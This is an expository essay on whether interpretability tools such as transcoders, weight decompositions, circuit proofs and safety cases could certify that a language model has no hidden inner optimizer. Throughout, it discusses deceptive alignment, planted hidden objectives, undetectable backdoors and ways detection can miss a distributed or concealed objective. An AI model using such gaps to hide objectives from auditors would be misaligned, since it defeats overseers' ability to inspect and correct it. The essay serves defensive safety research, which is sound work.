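A *transcoder* is a sparse dictionary that predicts the output of an MLP block from its input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to *cross-layer transcoders*, in which each entry reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. They could then draw an *attribution graph* for a given prompt, which shows how active entries influence one another and the next word.

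A cross-layer dictionary could help with an objective that a network assembles over many layers. If layers 5, 12 and 20 each adjust a rating, a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer might represent the rating as three unrelated entries. A single cross-layer entry could represent all three adjustments together.

The substitute doesn't behave exactly like the original model. The largest cross-layer transcoder matched the original's most likely next token on only 50% of prompts, according to a summary on the website Knowledge Atlas. Researchers therefore usually correct the substitute's errors. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes a "local" replacement model, which adds the reconstruction error back at each layer so that the MLP outputs match the original's exactly on the prompt being studied.

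The graph then contains *error nodes*. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) treats them as sources, like the words of the prompt. It measures an error node's direct effect by multiplying the error vector by the gradient, which estimates how much a small change at that point would affect a later node. This is an improvement on leaving the error out. If error nodes strongly influenced a model's decision to recommend a certain company, an auditor would know her explanation was missing something important. But no arrows lead into an error node, so the graph can't show what computed the error or what information it contains.

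Pruning could remove an objective even if the dictionary had captured it. To make graphs readable, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps only the most influential nodes, which together account for 80% of the total influence. A preference split among 200 entries, each with 0.05% of the influence, would have 10% in total. Pruning could still remove all 200 if they were among the weakest nodes.

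A cross-layer transcoder may also reproduce a network's behaviour through a different computation from the network's own. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* reports tests on a toy model whose true circuits were known. The transcoder replaced multi-step circuits with sums of single-step circuits. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this, because the single-step version can use fewer dictionary entries. The evidence for the same problem in real language models is only preliminary. In those models, cross-layer transcoders and ordinary ones sometimes gave sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

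This mistake would be especially serious for anyone looking for an inner optimizer. A network might compare several options over many layers and then choose one. If the transcoder replaced these steps with direct connections from situations to actions, the network would look like a collection of reflexes.

### Decomposing the weights instead

If an objective is implicit in a network's weights, no activation represents it for an SAE to reconstruct, but the weights that produce it must still be in the network. Parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues tested on toy networks, is meant to split those weights into separate mechanisms. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a newer version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

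VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Each piece, or subcomponent, measures how much of its input lies along $v_c$ and writes that amount along $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the parts add up to the original matrix. Training favours decompositions in which each input needs few subcomponents. Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, must also leave the output unchanged. To enforce this, the method searches for the combinations whose removal would change the output most.

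The result had about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each position in the text. Many had clear roles, and some performed a single computation spread over several attention heads. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand, changing what one subcomponent writes so that the model became much more likely to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They admit they picked a favourable case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects.

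The decomposition still leaves a good deal unexplained. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much by finding the point in the original model's training when it first predicted text as well as the decomposed version does. With every subcomponent included and only $\Delta$ removed, that point was 82% of the way through training. With only the subcomponents that the method identified as necessary for each input, it was between 8 and 12%. They note that an SAE for a single layer of GPT-4 scored 10%, although comparisons between such different models are uncertain.

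Removing the supposedly unnecessary parts can also change the model's predictions. After 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, the predictions had a KL divergence (a standard measure of difference) of 0.83 from the original, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit random interference between unrelated mechanisms, but they think much more robustness is achievable.

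Scaling the method up has been difficult. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried VPD on one weight matrix from each of several larger models. They showed a language model four texts on which a component was active and one from a different component, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The language model succeeded 20% of the time with VPD components from Gemma-2-2B and 22% with those from Qwen-3-8B.

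Cao and colleagues' own method, ASPD, reached 62% and 57%. It learns the weight components together with a sparse dictionary of activations, so each component is active only when a matching feature is. It also trains the components to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, whereas VPD uses the output of the whole model. When they deleted the components that most affected a chosen feature in Qwen-3-8B, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they deleted random components. The ratio for VPD was 0.9.

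However, ASPD's loss does not require the components to add up to the original weights, so the method gives up an important advantage of parameter decomposition and introduces a reconstruction error. Cao and colleagues also decomposed only one matrix in each of the larger models. The largest model they decomposed throughout was GPT-2 Small, which needed 442,368 components for its 72 matrices. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) reports results on Qwen3.5-27B, but its main aim is to extract compact circuits at a given level of accuracy, which is easier than explaining everything the weights do.

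Some objectives would be hard to isolate even with a much better decomposition. VPD separates mechanisms by relying on different inputs needing different ones, so it has little basis for separating an objective used on every input from other mechanisms that are always in use. If an objective affected behaviour only on inputs missing from the decomposition's training data, removing its weights would never change the output during training, and VPD would treat them as unnecessary. The weights would still be somewhere in the decomposition's sum, but nothing would draw a researcher's attention to them.

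A perfect decomposition of the Sokoban network would presumably recover the weights that extend paths and those that make competing directions suppress one another. But the network's preference for short routes emerges only when these parts interact over several updates, so researchers would need to know how the parts combine to discover it. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not the function that relates them, and that nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone.

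## Whether the absence of an inner optimizer could be certified

Suppose an auditor has searched a language model with probes, interventions, sparse dictionaries and weight decompositions, and has found no inner optimizer. She might report any of the following:

- A null result: her search found no inner optimizer.
- An absence claim: the model contains no inner optimizer.
- A safety claim: the model will not cause serious harm in a stated setting.

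Failing to find an inner optimizer supports the claim that a model has none only if the search would probably have found one that was there. Whether the model is safe is largely a separate question. A model that can only sort photographs may be harmless even if it contains an inner optimizer, and a model may give dangerous advice without one because it learned to imitate such advice.

*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025), a position paper from the company Lexsi Labs, argues that research on networks' internals can supply "verifiable causal evidence" for auditors, certifiers and insurers. Insurers, for example, could check a model for known patterns of deceptive alignment, in which it behaves well only to serve some hidden objective. A clean result would show only that the check found none of the known patterns. To conclude that the model has no inner optimizer,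 an auditor would need an agreed definition of an inner optimizer, full coverage of the model's computation, a single correct explanation of what she saw, and a reason to think her findings hold for every input.

### Defining what is absent

Researchers can disagree about whether a network is an inner optimizer even when they understand it fairly well, as they do about whether the Sokoban agent searches. Under a strict enough definition, an auditor could truthfully certify that the Sokoban agent has no inner optimizer, but its owner would still not know which routes it prefers. If the definition instead included anything with an objective in Colognese and Jose's sense, which covers a thermostat's set temperature, nearly every useful network would qualify, and the auditor could hardly ever certify that a network has no inner optimizer.

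A workable definition of an inner optimizer would be testable. It might require that the network assign values to at least two options before it chooses, and that changing those values change its choice in most contexts. This would settle many arguments, but it would leave out implicit objectives and loose collections of context-dependent dispositions. A certificate based on this definition would therefore cover only one of the forms a learned objective could take.

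### Covering the whole computation

Barez and colleagues imagine researchers who examine 30% of a model's computations and report finding no deception circuit. A circuit could be in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues recommend that such reports state their coverage, for example by saying that there was no deception circuit among the nodes and edges with the highest 10% of attribution scores, instead of saying that none exists.

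The 30% is hypothetical, and it isn't clear how to measure it. An auditor could examine 30% of a model's weights, 30% of its dictionary entries, or enough entries to explain 30% of the variance in its activations, and these would be quite different achievements.

Coverage also means something different for localized and distributed objectives. If an objective fits within one small part of the model and is equally likely to be in any part, an auditor who examines 30% of the model has a 30% chance of coming across it. If the objective is spread evenly over the whole model, she is certain to see some of it but may not recognize it. In the earlier example of a maze agent that builds up its rating over three layers, an auditor who examined only the layer that adjusts for walls would see an ordinary piece of navigation.

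Failing to record even one unit can leave a property of the whole network almost entirely undetermined. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the integrated information of four-unit networks, which is roughly how far a system works as a whole instead of as separate parts. When they left one unit unrecorded, networks with very different amounts of integrated information produced identical data. However many trials they ran, any valid 95% interval had to be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, which is 84% of the largest value such a network can have.

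Examining only the features that seem relevant is also risky. Barez and colleagues describe a safety team that checks the 1,000 dictionary features that seem most related to malicious behaviour. The team could miss a feature that contributes to deception but has a harmless description.

Sparse dictionaries add a further gap, because a transcoder may compute its outputs differently from the model, so a mechanism missing from the transcoder may still be in the model. Barez and colleagues suggest looking for a theorem that bounds how far the two computations can differ for a given reconstruction quality. Such a theorem would let an auditor draw at least some conclusions about the model from a search of the transcoder.

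### What a null result is worth

We can calculate how much a null result should change our minds. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the model contains an inner optimizer, and let $d$ be the probability that the tool detects one if it is there. If the tool never raises a false alarm, then

$$P(\text{inner optimizer} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

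Suppose 100 of 1,000 models contain an inner optimizer, so $p$ is 10%. A tool that detects 70% of them misses 30, and it also finds nothing in the 900 models without one. After a null result, the probability that a model contains an inner optimizer is therefore $30/930$, or 3.2%.

| Detection rate | Inner optimizers missed | Models in which the tool finds nothing | Probability after a null result |
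|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 970 | 7.2% |
| 70% | 30 | 930 | 3.2% |
| 90% | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1 | 901 | 0.1% |

The 30% tool barely helps. It also matches the example of partial coverage, assuming the auditor always recognizes a circuit in the part she examines. To lower the probability of an inner optimizer from 10% to 0.1%, she would need a detection rate of about 99.1%. Someone who started at 50% would still put the probability at 23% after a null result from the 70% tool.

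Using several tools helps if they miss different things. Two tools that each detect 70% and fail independently would together miss only 9 of the 100, which lowers the probability to about 1%. But if both tools use the same dictionary, they may well miss the same 30, and she would learn nothing new from the second null result.

The detection rate is hard to know because nobody has a collection of large language models that are known to have developed inner optimizers in ordinary training. Researchers therefore test their tools on objectives they plant themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded.

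A planted objective may be more compact than a natural one, because it comes from a short stretch of training aimed at a single target. Suppose a tool detects 90% of compact objectives but only 20% of distributed ones. Tests on planted objectives, all of them compact, would give a detection rate of 90% and a 1.1% probability that an objective is present after a null result. If half of all natural objectives are distributed, the true detection rate is 55% and the probability is 4.8%. But if scheming requires a relatively clean system, as Carlsmith suggests it may, the objectives that matter most might be easier to detect than average. We don't yet know which effect is larger.

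The number of test cases also limits how high a detection rate researchers can establish. A tool that finds the planted objective in all of 20 models could still have a detection rate of 86%, since a tool with that rate would find all 20 about 5% of the time ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$). To support a rate of 99% with the same confidence, it would have to succeed about 300 times in a row, on models that resemble the ones it will be used on. In their table of methods for different safety applications, Barez and colleagues list recall (the detection rate) and real cases as the priorities for auditing.

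The rate may also fall once developers rely on the tool. If they retrain a model until the tool no longer finds anything, training may have removed the objective or changed it into a form the tool misses. Barez and colleagues warn that capable models might learn to distribute a computation over many components in ways that resist analysis.

### More than one explanation

An auditor who had examined every component of a network would still have to decide what the components do together. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether the field's usual standards leave only one explanation, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1.

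Researchers commonly explain such a network either by finding a circuit that reproduces its outputs and then interpreting that circuit, or by proposing an algorithm and then looking for internal states that correspond to its steps. Neither approach gave a unique explanation. Many circuits reproduced the outputs perfectly, and a single circuit often had several consistent interpretations. When Méloux and colleagues proposed two different algorithms, both passed a strict causal test, in which changes to the network's internal states had exactly the effects that the algorithm predicted. Each algorithm also fitted the network in more than one place.

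Two explanations of a network could both pass an auditor's tests, even if one describes the network as comparing options and the other describes it as applying a list of rules. Whether she certifies that the network has no inner optimizer would then depend on which explanation she happened to find first.

The problem seems to extend beyond toy networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence of it in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that circuits with little overlap can produce the same behaviour. A large network has so many possible circuits that some are bound to give nearly the same output, and a small difference in output doesn't change the network's decision unless the decision was close. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging. It tested every subset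 of particular groups of neurons in three families of language models, and found alternative circuits less often when the model was confident of its answer.

That work also found that two standard ways of removing neurons, setting them to zero and giving them values from another input, produced completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Such choices matter more when a company submits a circuit as evidence than when a researcher publishes one for others to criticize. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) addresses this concern.

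Better tests remove some of the ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a system in which components A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is 1. Either component alone reproduces the system's behaviour, so looking for the smallest circuit doesn't settle which explanation is right. But if we set B to 1 while the input is 0, the real system outputs 1 and the circuit with only A still outputs 0. An explanation must therefore include both components to predict the effects of changing each one separately.

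### How explanations of one small network changed

One well-studied family of networks learns to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. The network receives two of the 120 permutations of five objects and must output the permutation that has the same effect as one followed by the other. It has one hidden layer, and there are only $120^2 = 14{,}400$ possible inputs, so researchers can test every input.

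*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and picks the answer that best matches the product. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of network on the same task but found instead that a neuron sorts permutations into sets, such as all those that send the first object to the fifth place. The neuron receives one number for each of the two inputs, and the numbers cancel when the answer belongs to a certain set. An active neuron therefore rules out that set, and many such neurons together leave only one possible answer.

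Stander and colleagues called this a complete reverse engineering of the network, although they also remarked on how hard it had been to be confident about anything even in so simple a setting. A year later, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) argued that both explanations were incomplete. The first left out how the network multiplies the matrices. The second was compatible with many choices of weights, some of which would make the network perform badly. The paper proposed a third explanation that accounts for the observations behind both.

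Wu and colleagues checked these explanations by turning them into proofs. For each of the 100 networks they trained, a program used an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Stander and colleagues' explanation gave no guarantee for any of the networks. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and gave no guarantee for roughly half. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks. Some of the others had visible irregularities, such as missing neurons that the explanation requires.

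Stander and colleagues supported their explanation with a series of causal interventions, which did not reveal the problem. When Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be right, they got results in the same direction. So an explanation can pass reasonable causal tests and still be wrong about how a network works.

These revisions did not overturn the 2023 observation that each neuron uses only one of the basic matrix forms into which such a task breaks down. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that training leads to this pattern in a similar network, assuming that each neuron squares its input and that training covers every possible pair. An auditor might therefore trust some claims about a network's parts well before she can trust a claim about the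 whole network, such as the claim that it contains no inner optimizer.

She would also have to repeat the work for each network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings produced different mechanisms even for simple clock-style addition.

### Every possible input

Rice's theorem does not rule out certifying that a network has no inner optimizer. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can decide whether the function computed by an arbitrary program has some property, unless all programs have it or none do. His theorem covers programs that accept inputs of any length and may never stop. A network with a limited context has finitely many possible inputs and takes a fixed number of steps on each, so in principle we could run it on all of them. The theorem also concerns what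 a program computes, whereas Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by how it computes.

The practical obstacle is the number of inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of texts of exactly 100 tokens is

$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}.$$

There are only about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

Running all these inputs would not be enough, because networks that work differently inside can produce the same outputs. He, Wu and colleagues built two networks, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain without any. At the moment they read the outputs, the two networks gave identical results for every input, so no number of input-output trials could distinguish them. When they also recorded a single internal unit, about 17 trials gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network.

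Proofs can cover many inputs without running the network on each one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head. Each had learned to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million such sequences, and four was the longest sequence length for which checking every sequence was feasible.

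They found that the networks attend much more to larger numbers and then copy whatever they attend to. This let them group sequences. In one proof, for example, they only had to check sequences with at most three different numbers, because a network that gets all the relevant ones right must also get sequences with more different numbers right. Wherever their explanation left something out, they assumed that the missing part had the worst possible effect.

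| Proof | Estimated operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's pathways separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention grows with the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining two sources of variation | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proofs that needed less computation relied on more understanding and gave weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues trace much of this weakness to small errors that accumulated when they replaced some of the network's matrices with simpler ones. They did not know how these errors combine, so they had to assume the worst. In one case the resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. Errors with random signs would mostly cancel, as interference between features does,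 but a proof has to allow for the errors all having the same sign unless someone can show that they do not.

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for arguments about typical errors. That seems reasonable for random noise, but an auditor is worried about unusual inputs on which a learned objective would matter, and arguments about typical errors give little assurance about those.

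Their guarantees also concern accuracy, which is easy to specify. A network with a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% could still be wrong on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and the guarantee does not identify which ones. To prove that a network has no inner optimizer, researchers would first have to define that property as precisely as "outputs the largest number".

Deliberate concealment can make certification even harder. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of network can plant behaviour that no efficient test will detect.

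### Bounded claims that experiments can support

He, Wu and colleagues worked out which claims about a network's mechanism a finite experiment can certify. Imagine all the possible networks for which the claim would be false. Let $D^*$ measure how much evidence each trial gives, on average, for distinguishing the real network from the hardest of these to tell apart from it, when the experimenter divides her trials in the best way. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials can certify the claim. Otherwise, a certificate with an error probability of at most $\alpha$ needs on average at least

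$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials.

As an illustration, suppose the claim is that copying the activations of two attention heads from one prompt to another changes the model's answer as intended more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is $q$, each trial gives

$$D^* = q \ln\frac{q}{0.9} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.1}.$$

With $q = 0.95$ this is about 0.0167, and certifying the claim with a 5% chance of error takes at least 180 trials. With $q = 0.91$ it takes at least 5,200 trials. The claim is true in both cases, but with $q = 0.91$ the real network is much harder to tell apart from one for which the claim is false.

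The method works on real models. He, Wu and colleagues registered 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, along with predictions of how many interventions it would take to certify each one. They certified 220 of the claims, and the number of interventions fell within the predicted range about nine times in ten. They also certified a mechanism for refusing requests.

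Some of their findings are about absence. In GPT-2 Small, no single attention head and no pair of heads was enough to carry the answer in a task about identifying a person in a sentence. The model has 144 heads, which makes

$$144 + \binom{144}{2} = 10{,}440$$

possibilities, and they ruled out every one. An auditor could make a similar claim about a learned objective. For example, she might certify that no pair of heads carries a state that changes which company a model recommends, on a particular set of prompts and by a particular measure. Her certificate would say nothing about sets of three heads or about MLP blocks. A widely distributed objective could satisfy it easily.

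Inputs that she does not test are a more serious limitation. Suppose a model has an inner optimizer that is inactive on all of her prompts and leaves no trace in the activations she records. A second model without the optimizer would give her the same data, so $D^*$ would be zero, and no number of trials on those prompts could certify the optimizer's absence. She would have to find prompts that activate it or study the weights.

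A certificate also stops being valid when the model changes. Thirty recurrent networks in the same study reached 100% accuracy on the same task, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the relevant information contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In one language model, the smallest sufficient set of heads grew from two to three and shrank back to two during the second half of training, so a claim that was true at one point could have been false soon after.

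### Networks designed for easier inspection

Developers could also train networks that are simpler to audit. Sengupta and colleagues want designs with separate modules, few active connections and a limited number of features per unit. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained small language models in which most weights are exactly zero. On simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string in computer code, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

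This could make exhaustive searches far more practical. If the same 16-fold reduction applied to the components of the whole network, an auditor would have about $16^2 = 256$ times fewer pairs to test and $16^3 = 4{,}096$ times fewer triples. Sparse connections also leave less room for an objective to overlap with unrelated computations.

However, these models need much more computation than ordinary ones to reach the same ability. A developer could use a sparse model as a readable stand-in for a more capable one, but the auditor would then be searching a substitute again. Sparse weights also do not make an objective explicit. The Sokoban network's preference for short routes comes from the timing of a few repeated steps, and it could exist in a network with very few connections.

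### Safety without proof of absence

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers write them for aircraft and nuclear power stations. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes how AI developers could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even though it could do harm. Only the last of these arguments depends heavily on what the model is pursuing.

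Suppose a null result has lowered the probability of an inner optimizer to 3.2%, and that the developer's other safeguards would stop such a model from causing serious harm 95% of the time. The probability of serious harm is then $0.032 \times 0.05$, or 0.16%, which is lower than either the search or the safeguards would have achieved alone. But the developer should not take the 95% from tests on ordinary accidents, because a model that is trying to get past the safeguards might find the cases in which they all fail together.

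The safety case should also specify the setting it covers. A model that only answers questions may later gain tools or longer-lasting memory, and the old argument would no longer apply. Barez and colleagues recommend combining evidence about a model's internals with behavioural tests, adversarial testing and, where possible, formal verification. They also want developers to keep checking after deployment that their tools still work, because a steering vector or a monitor can fail without an error message.

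Neel Nanda, who helped develop the first explanation of the permutation networks, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that studying a model's internals is unlikely to become reliable enough to guarantee that a very capable system is not deceiving us. He thinks the same of methods that study only behaviour. He still considers interpretability worth pursuing because it can catch some problems that other methods miss, but he thinks developers should treat it as one of several defences.

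The case for complete reverse engineering is that an objective could be in whatever part of a network researchers have not explained, so only a full explanation could justify claiming that it is absent. The work on proofs gives this some support. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations led to tighter guarantees, and Wu and colleagues discovered gaps in their own understanding because their proofs failed. Researchers who aim for complete explanations therefore have a way to notice when they have fallen short, which a search for suspicious features does not provide.

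Barez and colleagues report the objections that full understanding may be impractical and that waiting for it would delay useful systems. Training cross-layer transcoders for a 9-billion-parameter model already takes thousands of GPU-hours, and the transcoders fall well short of explaining the model completely.

Nanda's position is the better guide for a developer who must soon decide whether to release a model, because the developer needs a safety claim and can support it with several kinds of imperfect evidence. It does not explain how to establish that the model has no inner optimizer. Complete reverse engineering might establish this, but Wu and colleagues' attempt covered only about half of a set of networks with one hidden layer and 14,400 possible inputs.
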